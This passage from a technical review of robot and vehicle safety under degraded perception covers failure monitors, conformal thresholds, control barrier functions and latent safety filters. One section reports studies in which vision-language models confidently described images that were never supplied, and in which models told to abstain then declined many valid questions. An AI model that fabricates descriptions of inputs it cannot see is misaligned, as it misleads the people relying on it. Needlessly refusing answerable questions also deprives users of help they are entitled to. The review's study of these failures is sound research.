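Collecting failures can be dangerous, so Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) designed *VLA-FAIL* to work without examples of them. One part measures how far the VLA's features are from their training average, relative to how much they normally vary. The other compares successive action chunks where they overlap. Suppose one chunk predicts gripper positions of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 cm, and the next predicts 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 cm for the same moments. The monitor divides the average difference,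 4 cm, by the range of movement in the new chunk, also 4 cm, which gives a score of 1 along that axis. It smooths the scores because a robot may have a good reason to change its plan once.

The failure monitor in *VLA-FAIL* added only 1 to 3 ms per decision. Across six real tasks, the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 to 1.00 for the model X-VLA and 0.63 to 0.96 for π0.5. This measure rises when failures are more common, so π0.5's lower range may not mean that its failures are harder to detect. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

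Few of these tests isolate degraded images. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's view with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to recognise the steps just before a failure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972, while disagreement between actions scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe scored 0.689 on shifted camera images, which were absent from its training.

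The 0.972 figure is probably optimistic because the training and test episodes used the same tasks and starting positions. Even with the threshold set so that only 5% of steps on unaltered images exceeded it, the probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per episode on those images. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA also fails often without the rectangle. The paper also reports no failures in 100 episodes with altered colours but 43 failures with unaltered images, which is hard to explain.

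Detectors can also become outdated. Jadhav and colleagues replayed recordings of 434 runs in which four vision-language-action models (VLAs) controlled real robot arms. A detector that stayed fixed after training had an AUROC of 0.62 on its original task, but 0.536 after the task and the VLA's weights changed. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the detector now ranks failures above successes only slightly more often than chance. Their method refits the detector's last layer after every episode. It scored 0.656 after the change, but 0.56 before it, which was worse than the fixed detector. The study didn't test fog or a dirty lens on the real arms.

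### Conformal prediction

Someone has to choose a threshold for every monitor. Conformal prediction can set one by using past errors to bound the next error, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. For example, engineers could use it to set a bound that a network's distance error stays within 90% of the time.

1. They collect 99 images that the network did not train on, with the true distance for each.
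2. They calculate the size of the network's error on each image.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. They choose the 90th smallest as the bound, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 m and the network later estimates that a person is 1.6 m away, the controller assumes the person is at least 1.2 m away.

This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is sorted with the 99 old ones, provided the new image comes from the same conditions. In 90 of those places, the new error is no larger than the bound. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new data would not change their probabilities.

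Fog breaks this condition if the 99 images were taken on clear days. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and fog makes each one three times as large. The 0.4 m bound then holds only about 42% of the time, but the software still treats it as a 90% bound.

Including fog in the calibration data only partly solves the problem, because the 90% is an average over all conditions. If 5% of the images are foggy, the bound could fail on every foggy image and still hold for 90% of all images, provided it held for 94.7% of the clear ones. Engineers could calculate a separate bound for fog, but they would need enough foggy images, and the car would have to recognise when to use it.

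Images from a single drive are also a poor calibration set. At 20 frames a second, 99 successive frames cover only five seconds and are nearly identical, so they provide far less information than 99 separate scenes.

Failure detectors apply the same idea to whole episodes. *SAFE* sets a threshold for each moment so that no more than a chosen share of successful episodes should ever cross it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. When Jadhav and colleagues changed the simulated conditions, *SAFE*'s false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%, against a target of 10%. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) improved detection under changed conditions by altering scenes and instructions in both the training and calibration data. This can prepare a detector only for changes similar to the ones its developers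 thought of.

Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold. In the method from Jadhav and colleagues, a false alarm raises it by 0.045 and a successful episode without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore balances nine successes without one, which pushes the false-alarm rate towards 10%. The measured rate was 8.2% to 8.9% overall, but 19% to 37% when lighting and objects changed together. The mathematical guarantee is also slow to become useful, because it allows the rate to be 21 percentage points off target after 100 successes and about 2 points off after 1,000. The method needs the outcome of each episode to adjust the threshold, so it can't correct the threshold during a robot's first encounter with fog.

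### Whether models report that they cannot see

A VLM may not say that an image is unusable, even when the image is missing entirely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included the kind of instructions that benchmarks commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

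In one experiment, a model became less accurate and seemed to answer more cautiously when told that it had no image and should guess. A separate sensor check might therefore change a model's behaviour by telling it that its image is missing, though the experiment did not involve a robot.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small VLMs on 100 food photographs with four possible answers each. In severe low light, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

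Ferdous also measured the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones well in moderate low light (AUROC 0.92) but much less well in severe low light (0.62). The title's claim that the models "know" when they are wrong is too strong, because many of the high scores are based on very few wrong answers, and the score for clean images is based on only one. Ferdous sensibly recommends checking image quality before the model receives the image.

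Developers can train a model to decline to answer when an image doesn't support an answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models on questions paired with the correct image, a blank image or a wrong image. After training, the share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and the models stopped inventing answers for blank images. Most remaining errors involved a real image of the right type that did not belong to the question. A frozen camera frame is similar because it shows the correct kitchen or road, but at an earlier time.

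A check outside the model can also help. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used a separate image-and-text network to test whether each image was relevant to the question. The check reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 14 vision-language models from between 57.3% and 75.0% to 7.5%.

The models that learned to decline also rejected some valid images. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three VLMs with an instruction to abstain when an answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL, which had answered every question without the instruction, declined 28% to 56% of them with it, depending on the dataset. (The paper's table labels these figures as 0.28% to 0.56%, but with 2,000 questions per dataset, they only make sense as fractions.) The models' outputs still depended on the image when they declined, so a refusal doesn't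 prove that a model cannot see. Some refusals may have been right, since the original answers were not always correct.

All these tests used models that answer questions, not VLAs that control machines. The nearest evidence for VLAs is that action-token probabilities performed weakly in *SAFE* and that Alpamayo R1's explanations sounded equally confident with clean and corrupted images. Many VLAs output only actions, so they have no way to report that they cannot see.

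### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks 20 images a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of good images, it raises 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds.

One remedy for false alarms is to require five alarms in a row, which adds a delay of about 0.25 s. A car at 30 m/s travels 7.5 m in that time. If errors in successive images were independent, five false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 years of continuous operation.

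A reflection that triggers a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next, so the false alarms are not independent. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the 720 false alarms come in about 72 runs, averaging ten images each. About 66% of those runs last at least five images, so the rule would still leave about 47 alarms an hour.

The rule also delays real alarms, especially from a weak monitor. If the monitor detects a real fault in 90% of images, independently each time, it needs about seven images on average, or 0.35 s, to get five detections in a row. If it detects the fault in only half of them, it needs an average of 62 images, or 3.1 s, during which the car would travel 93 m.

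*OGAM* (2026) monitors whether a VLA's attention is on the right object and stops the episode only if its alarm lasts for three seconds. It caught 87% to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful episodes, but the tests varied the wording of instructions, not image quality. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into the episode. Stopping then saves time on a hopeless task but may be too late to prevent damage. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 had moved other objects in 23% of episodes after about five seconds.

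Papers on failure detection often define "early" so loosely that an early alarm can still come too late for the robot to avoid harm. Jadhav and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run of the task would have ended. By that measure, their monitor caught 48% of LIBERO-10 failures early, compared with 39% for a fixed monitor. They use this cut-off partly because failed simulations run until the time limit. Without it, an alarm based only on elapsed time would have caught every failure in one set of tasks, with false alarms in only 10% of successful runs.

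Combining monitors catches more failures, but their false alarms also add up. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a check on the consistency of actions caught 99% of erratic failures in a box-closing task. When a vision-language model also judged the robot's progress, the system caught all failures, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the machine responds to an alarm, because slowing a robot arm for a second does little harm, while stopping a car in a motorway lane can cause a crash.

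## Widening the safety margin as perception gets worse

A safety margin lets a robot respond gradually as its perception gets worse, whereas an alarm about bad perception usually triggers an abrupt response, such as a stop. As its estimate of a person's distance becomes less reliable, the robot can approach more slowly and continue its task. Engineers can use control barrier functions (CBFs) to calculate how much slower it must go for a given perception error.

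### How a control barrier function limits speed

Suppose a robot moves in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle and can set its velocity directly, with no braking delay. The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle.

1. The safety function is h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. It must never fall below zero.
2. If the robot approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at v metres per second, so h changes at a rate of −v.
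3. The CBF condition lets h fall no faster than γh, where γ is a gain that the designer chooses. Less remaining room therefore means a slower permitted approach.
4. Combining these gives −v ≥ −γ(d − 0.5), or v ≤ γ(d − 0.5).

With a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away, at up to 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and not at all from 0.5 m. If it always moves as fast as the limit allows, its remaining distance to the 0.5 m boundary halves every 0.69 s, and it never crosses that boundary. A higher gain lets it approach faster and slow down later.

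Most robots have more than one direction of movement, so engineers write the motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The condition becomes

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The first term is the rate at which h would change without any command, the second is the effect of the command, and α(h) generalises γh. The safety filter finds the command that satisfies this inequality and differs least from the one the policy proposed. The proof that h stays above zero requires the filter to have the true state x at every moment.

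### A buffer for perception error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted the condition for a controller that has only the estimate x̂. They assume a known bound ε on the size of the perception error. A term computed from x̂ can then differ from its true value by at most ε times the steepest rate at which that term changes with the state, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant. Subtracting the largest possible difference gives

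L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. Any command that passes this test also passes the original one for the true state, provided the error really is within ε.

In the one-dimensional example, L₁ is zero because the robot doesn't move without a command. L₃ is zero because a command of 1 m/s shortens the distance by 1 m each second wherever the robot is. L₂ equals the gain, 1 per second. At an estimated distance of 2 m, the condition is therefore v ≤ 1.5 − ε.

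| Error bound ε | True distance could be | Permitted approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 1.9–2.1 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.5–2.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5–3.5 m | 0 m/s |
| 1.8 m | 0.2–3.8 m | −0.3 m/s (retreat) |

The term L₃‖u‖ matters when an error can change the effect of a command. If a robot misjudges the direction of an obstacle, a turn meant to avoid it may bring the robot closer. For Yun and Azizan's simulated quadruped, this term makes up about 96% of the buffer at a command size of 1.5, so smaller commands greatly reduce the buffer.

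Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When they offset the measured pitch by a constant 0.2, an ordinary CBF filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The results were the same when software trained on 800 labelled examples estimated the pitch from camera images. In that run, the robust filter's largest estimation error was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2. The paper shows only one run per filter in each test, so the results demonstrate the mathematics more than they measure reliability.

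The error bound also determines how much training data the perception software needs. In the model Dean and colleagues use, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from similar states. If that part dominates, halving the tolerable error takes four times as many examples. A robot that cannot retreat can tolerate an error no larger than its remaining room, so it needs the densest data near obstacles. Dean and colleagues also note that machine learning usually measures average error, whereas this safety guarantee requires a bound on the error in every state.

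Dense fog also undermines their assumption that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, because a road with a hidden car can look the same as an empty one. A bound would have to cover both possibilities to be valid, and a bound that large would stop the vehicle from entering any space it cannot see.

### When no permitted action remains

At ε = 1.8 m, the robot in the example must retreat at 0.3 m/s, because it may be only 0.2 m from the obstacle. If there is a wall behind the robot, the robot has no permitted action.

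According to the theory, a solution exists if the command has a reliable enough effect on h or if the system stays safe without a command. The first condition assumes that the robot can issue commands of any size in any direction. A robot that cannot reverse must therefore rely on the second condition, which in the example holds only up to ε = 1.5 m.

The controller must still output a command when no command satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues therefore add a heavily penalized slack variable δ that relaxes the condition, and they acknowledge that the relaxed controller may not enforce the safety constraint. Yun and Azizan also add a slack variable, with a penalty weight of 100. If their policy commands 3 m/s when the limit is 1.4 m/s, the solver outputs about 1.41 m/s, a trivial violation. But if the robot must retreat at 0.3 m/s and cannot, the solver sets δ to 0.3 and outputs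 zero speed. The command looks like an ordinary stop, although the condition has failed. A supervisor could start a fallback when δ is large.

### Scaling the margin with uncertainty

A fixed ε has to cover the worst conditions the robot will meet, which makes the robot needlessly slow in good ones. ATOM-CBF, which Yun and Azizan published in November 2025, recalculates ε for every measurement. It uses an uncertainty score from either a deep ensemble or SCOD. They calibrate it as follows:

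1. They run the perception network on familiar data with known true states, and record its error and uncertainty score for each example. For the simulated race car, this took 40,000 lidar scans.
2. They discard examples whose scores are more than one standard deviation from the average. With SCOD, 34,076 scans remained.
3. They find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty, separately for the obstacle's distance and its direction.
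4. During operation, they multiply both ratios by the current score, then take the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is ε.

For the car with SCOD, the ratios were 0.0369 for distance and 0.0178 for direction. The average score on familiar data was 4.28, which gives an ε of about 0.18. Unfamiliar obstacles raised the average score to about 2.5 times that, and ε to about 0.44. The ensemble gave a similar ε of 0.20 on familiar data, but its scores for unfamiliar obstacles were often at least ten times higher, which would put ε at 2 or more.

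This difference largely explains the results. The table covers 1,000 runs per filter with unfamiliar shapes. "Deadlock" means the car got stuck before reaching its goal.

| Filter | Reached goal | Deadlock | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In this simulation, h measures how far the car points away from the obstacle, and the condition lets the car stand still only if h is at least ε. An ε of 2 would therefore require the car to face more than 115° away from the obstacle, but its goal was directly behind the obstacle and it couldn't reverse. The ensemble was better than SCOD at recognising unfamiliar scans but made the car much less useful, so a good detector of unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily estimate the error well.

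In the quadruped simulation, which imitated the low contrast of dense fog, both versions of ATOM-CBF prevented every collision in 100 trials. With the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 97% of trials. But the robot had no goal to reach and could back away, so the test doesn't show whether it could still do anything useful while avoiding collisions.

The lack of collisions in these tests is only empirical evidence of safety, because nothing proves that the error stays within ε on unfamiliar data. With SCOD, the car's true distance from the obstacle was within the calculated distance margin only 20.58% of the time. The combined ε is just 11% larger than that margin, so it was probably also too small much of the time. The car may have avoided collisions because its safety function depends heavily on direction, for which the margin held 54% of the time, and because the filter uses worst-case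 Lipschitz constants.

With no collisions in 1,000 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about 0.3%. With none in 100 runs, the limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to similar scenes in the same simulators. Both tests used a single stationary obstacle and gave the filter the obstacle's radius in advance.

Step 2 of the calibration is another weakness. It discards some examples with a low uncertainty score but a substantial error, where the robot is confidently wrong. Keeping nearly all the examples more than doubled the distance ratio, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. Yun and Azizan treat the cut-off for discarding examples as a way to adjust caution. But a developer who adjusts it to improve performance is choosing to ignore some confident errors that have already occurred in familiar conditions.

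### Margins based on probability and range

A fixed bound treats an error of 1 cm and an error of ε as equally possible. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a belief, which is a probability distribution over the true state. A Kalman filter updates the belief's mean μ and standard deviation σ by combining predicted motion with new measurements.

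For the robot that must stay 0.5 m away, their safety function with a risk level of 5% is

h = μ − 0.5 − 2.06σ

This requires the average distance in the worst 5% of cases to be at least 0.5 m. With μ = 2 m, a constant σ of 0.2 m and a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to about 1.09 m/s. If σ is 0.6 m instead, the limit drops to 0.26 m/s. The requirement is stricter than a 95% chance of keeping the distance, which needs a margin of only 1.64σ, although Walia and colleagues describe the two as equivalent.

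Their main addition is measurement noise that grows with the measured quantity. For example, a distance sensor with a typical error of 5% plus a separate error of 0.05 m has a combined error of about 0.11 m at 2 m and 1.0 m at 20 m. A fixed bound large enough for the far reading would be much too cautious for the near one. In simulations of one robot moving along a line and another following a path, they report safer and less conservative control than with a fixed-noise model.

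The method doesn't directly solve fog or glare. Walia and colleagues explicitly exclude lighting and occlusion from the errors they model as depending on the state. Their bell-shaped belief also fits poorly when fog may be hiding a car, because the car is either there or not, and an average of the two possibilities matches neither. Even in good conditions, a new measurement can shift the belief outside the safe set in one step, so the method can only limit the probability of this.

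Limited sensor range is a separate problem from measurement error. An ordinary CBF filter needs the value of h everywhere, including for obstacles the sensors can't reach. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) proposes two filters that act only when h is below a threshold representing the sensing range.

The first multiplies the CBF condition by a "gate" that rises smoothly from zero to one as the robot gets closer. The response is still abrupt, because multiplying an inequality by a positive number leaves the same set of permitted commands. If the threshold is h = 1 m, the gain is 1 per second and the policy asks for 3 m/s, the speed drops immediately from 3 to 1 m/s when the robot crosses the threshold.

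The second filter scales the correction itself. With a cubic transition that Smaili and Berkane suggest, the robot in the same example moves at 1.75 m/s when h is 0.5 m, where the ordinary limit would be 0.5 m/s, and at about 0.18 m/s when h is 0.1 m, where the limit would be 0.1 m/s. The smoother response therefore lets the robot approach much faster, though the filter applies the full correction at the boundary.

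Neither filter includes a term for measurement error, and the threshold stays the same when fog shortens the sensors' range. The proofs also assume that a command changes the rate of approach immediately and can be as large as necessary, but a car's brakes reduce speed gradually and have limited force. A car that needs 90 m to stop but can detect obstacles only within 50 m has to slow down before any obstacle comes into range.

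### Driving limits from weather labels

Yang and colleagues' VLM-CASE uses a vision-language model to label driving conditions and adapts to both visibility and grip. A table converts the road-surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads and 0.2 for snow. If tyre grip is the only limit, these values give braking distances of about 25, 51 and 102 m at 20 m/s. The labels for weather, time of day and lighting produce a visibility score o between 0 and 1.

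The required gap to the vehicle ahead allows for the car's response time, its own braking and the other vehicle's braking. It also includes a visibility margin:

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here d₀ is a base distance, τ is a time that makes the margin grow with speed, and α is an exponent no larger than 1. With α = 0.5, a 10% loss of visibility already adds 32% of the full margin, so the formula adds more distance than Yang and colleagues suggest when they write that a moderate loss adds only a little.

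The visibility score is less cautious because it is an average. If dense fog scores 0 and daylight scores 1, a foggy day scores 0.5, even if the driver can hardly see the road. In steady following tests, the average gap was 24.0 m on a clear day, 41.3 m in daytime fog and 47.6 m on a clear but unlit night. Using the lowest score instead would prevent daylight from compensating for dense fog.

A controller used these limits in the CARLA driving simulator. In the hardest test, the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, and the team compared versions of the controller that adapted to different conditions. Each figure is the success rate over 18 runs.

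| Limits adapt to | Wet road, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| Visibility only | 100% | 50.0% |
| Friction only | 94.4% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Adapting to friction clearly helped on snow. Only one run out of 18 provides evidence that adapting to visibility prevents failures, although this adaptation also left more time to react. On the wet road, the average minimum time to collision rose from 2.7 to 4.6 s. Dense fog was tested only in steady following, where no controller failed.

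A more serious limitation is that the visibility margin applies only to a vehicle the car has already detected. The controller switches off car following when there is no valid vehicle ahead. If fog hid a stationary truck, VLM-CASE would therefore not slow the car to match how far it can see, even though the earlier stopping calculation requires this. The tests without a vehicle ahead varied only the road surface.

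Yang and colleagues describe the limits as formally guaranteed, but the guarantee depends on correct labels. After training on simulated images, the model got all four labels right in 98.3% of test images from the same simulator, up from 42.5% before training. If the model labelled snow as dry road, the controller would assume four times the available grip.

The required margin can also grow faster than a vehicle can widen its gap. In the car-following tests at 90 km/h, the average gap was 36 m in clear conditions and 66 m on the darkest night. If visibility dropped that much at once, a car following at 36 m would be 30 m too close. Driving 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead, it would need 15 s to widen the gap to 66 m.

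### Filters attached to vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches AEGIS to the vision-language-action model π0.5. AEGIS uses a series of perception programs to distinguish obstacles from the object the arm should grasp. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the camera image to identify the most critical obstacle. A detector locates the obstacle, and depth measurements turn it into a cloud of points. AEGIS encloses these points in an ellipsoid and uses a control barrier function to keep the gripper's own ellipsoid away from it.

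The paper proves that the gripper will not touch the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids enclose both objects. In 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, AEGIS avoided collisions in 68.9%, compared with 17.1% for π0.5 alone. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its path.

Despite the proof, collisions occurred in 31.1% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to perception errors, in which AEGIS identified the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. One cause is that AEGIS removes stray points by discarding the 20% farthest from the centre of the cloud, and some of these may belong to the obstacle. The value of h can then stay positive throughout a collision, because the software calculates it from an ellipsoid that is too small. Some collisions also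 involved parts of the arm that the filter does not protect.

To avoid obstacles, the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the vision-language-action (VLA) model's training data, such as unusually high ones. The model then behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. A wider margin would probably make this happen more often.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses outdated obstacle positions. Its filter, KNOWS, locates every object again at each step, 20 times a second. It takes the object that a particular part of the VLA attends to most as the target and treats all the others as obstacles. The paper compares KNOWS with a filter that receives the obstacle's true shape and position at the start but never updates them. The table gives collision rates with π0.5, averaged over four sets of tasks.

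| Filter | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Obstacle position fixed at start | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS, updated every step | 27% | 27% |

The outdated filter was hardly better than no filter when an obstacle moved. It did better than KNOWS when nothing moved, because one perfect measurement was more useful than a stream of imperfect ones.

KNOWS takes some useful precautions. If the VLA's attention doesn't clearly favour one object, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, and if no safe action exists, the arm makes an emergency stop. But when the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, the filter keeps using the object's last known position, so it could miss the object moving. The choice of target also depends on the policy that the filter is supposed to check. If a blurred image made the VLA reach for a person's hand, and the tracker listed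 the hand as an object, the filter could stop treating the hand as an obstacle.

Neither filter enlarges its ellipsoids when perception becomes less certain, and neither paper reports tests with fog, glare or blur. Either filter could in principle add the buffer of Dean and colleagues, but tabletop tasks leave little room for it. If a glass stands 4 cm from the cup the arm must grasp, a 5 cm margin around the glass makes the task impossible.

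### Separation distances for industrial robots

Factories already use a margin with explicit terms for measurement error and delay. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a minimum separation distance for what it calls speed and separation monitoring. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives the formula:

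S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it reacts |
| S_s | The robot's movement while stopping |
| C | How far a person can reach into the monitored area before detection |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position |

IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the content of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring, is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications and cells. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* also describes the 2025 revision as incorporating the once separate specification. However, ISO (2025) still presents the new edition as complementing ISO/TS 15066, so a company designing a robot cell should start with ISO 10218-2:2025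 and check which document its customer or certifier expects it to cite.

Z_d, the uncertainty about the person's position, plays the same role as ε, so adding 0.1 m to it adds 0.1 m to the required distance. The robot's own position usually matters little, since *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts its uncertainty at typically 0.1 mm. For the person's position, the paper lists errors from aligning the point clouds, simplifying them into blocks and using a low-resolution scanner. Fog or a dirty lens could make Z_d much larger, but the formula provides no way to measure the increase while the robot is working.

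Delay often increases the required distance between a person and a robot more than position error does, because both keep moving during the delay. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s, the gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so an extra 0.3 s of processing adds 0.78 m to the required distance. A monitor that waits for five consecutive alarms at 20 images a second adds a delay of 0.25 s, or about 0.65 m. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, functional-safety standards require designers to use worst-case execution times, so a neural network that is usually fast but occasionally slow needs the larger margin all the time.

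The robust CBF condition has no separate term for delay. If the 2 m estimate in the first example is 0.3 s old and the gap has been closing at 2.6 m/s, the true distance is 1.22 m, and ε must include the 0.78 m difference. The condition must also account for the person's speed. Even if the 2 m estimate is exact and current, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s exceeds the permitted closing speed of 1.5 m/s, so the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s.

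The industrial formula is meant to ensure that the robot can stop before contact, so a person may walk up to the stationary robot without breaking the rule. An arm fixed to a table has little room to retreat, so it can meet this constraint more easily than a minimum distance that must hold however the person moves.

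## Safety filters that learn from camera images

The filters described so far limit a distance, an angle or a speed, which an engineer can write as a formula, but "don't spill" and "don't burn" have no such formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. Even if an engineer knew the position of every sweet, they would struggle to write a function that separates safe states from spills, or to model how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect each other.

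A useful safety filter has to intervene before a failure becomes unavoidable, which can be before the camera shows anything wrong. If a robot arm yanks the closed end of a bag of sweets upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next, although the camera still shows a full bag. Anyone can recognise spilled sweets in a photograph, so a network can learn to recognise them from labelled images, but by the time they appear in an image it is too late to prevent the spill.

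### How a latent safety filter works

The latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues propose combines several learned components:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images, and usually the joint positions, into a list of numbers z called the latent state.
2. A world model f predicts the latent state that will follow an action a. It learns from recordings of the robot's movements.
3. A classifier ℓ(z) returns a positive number if z looks safe and a negative one if it shows a failure. It learns from labelled images.
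4. A value function V(z) scores how close the robot will come to failure from z if it acts as safely as it can. A negative score means that failure is unavoidable.
5. A backup policy chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

When the task policy proposes an action, the filter uses the world model to predict the next latent state. If the value of that state is at or below a small positive threshold, the filter substitutes the backup policy's action.

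The value function comes from the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

The term maxₐ V(f(z, a)) is the value of the best state the robot can reach next. The equation takes the smaller of the two terms, so a single unavoidable failure makes the value negative, no matter how safe the later states are.

Suppose ℓ(z) is 0.6 for a bag that is still full, and the robot can either keep pulling or lower the bag. If pulling leads to a state with a value of −0.4 and lowering leads to one with a value of 0.3, V(z) is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.3. If the bag is already moving too fast and the two values are −0.4 and −0.2, V(z) is −0.2, even though nothing has spilled yet.

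A latent state can contain hundreds of numbers, so developers can't solve the equation exactly. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to approximate V and the backup policy by trial and error inside the world model. To make the training converge, they replace the right-hand side with (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ·min{…}, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, unrelated to the gain in the CBF condition.

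The real robot therefore doesn't have to spill thousands of bags, but the world model must be trained on some real examples of spills. For the Skittles task, the team recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the failures by hand.

In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one example, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, once they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%. On the real arm, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a policy that had learned a risky grasp. This matches a drop from 11 runs to 4, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 15 runs per condition.

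Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AnySafe* that a classifier of latent states doesn't show how near a state is to failure. The filter's scores are therefore not distances, so when the image is blurred an engineer can't add 10 cm to the margin and can only raise the threshold on V. Their own filter lets the user define a failure with a picture and keeps the latent state from becoming too similar to that of the picture. This makes the score continuous, but fog might make the camera image less similar to a clear picture of the failure, so the score could improve as the danger increases.

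### When the world model predicts a safe future

The value function learns from the world model's predictions, including the wrong ones. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car that must avoid a region missing from its training data. The world model predicts that a car entering this region will suddenly jump to a safe position, so the value function can learn to treat entering the region as harmless.

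A check for unfamiliar latent states may miss this mistake, because the state after the jump is familiar. UNISafe, the filter Seo and colleagues published in May 2025, instead checks whether the step from one state to the next is familiar. In the robot-arm tasks, it uses an ensemble of five small networks that each predict the next latent state as a bell curve. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the five curves combined, minus the average entropy of the individual curves. If all five networks predict the same wide curve, the outcome is random but well understood, and u is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, u is large.

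UNISafe then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and u_max is the highest acceptable uncertainty. An overly uncertain step therefore counts as a failure, just as a spill does, and the value function learns to avoid states that lead to one. The team sets u_max by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, which, as in *SAFE*, limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

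In the main simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
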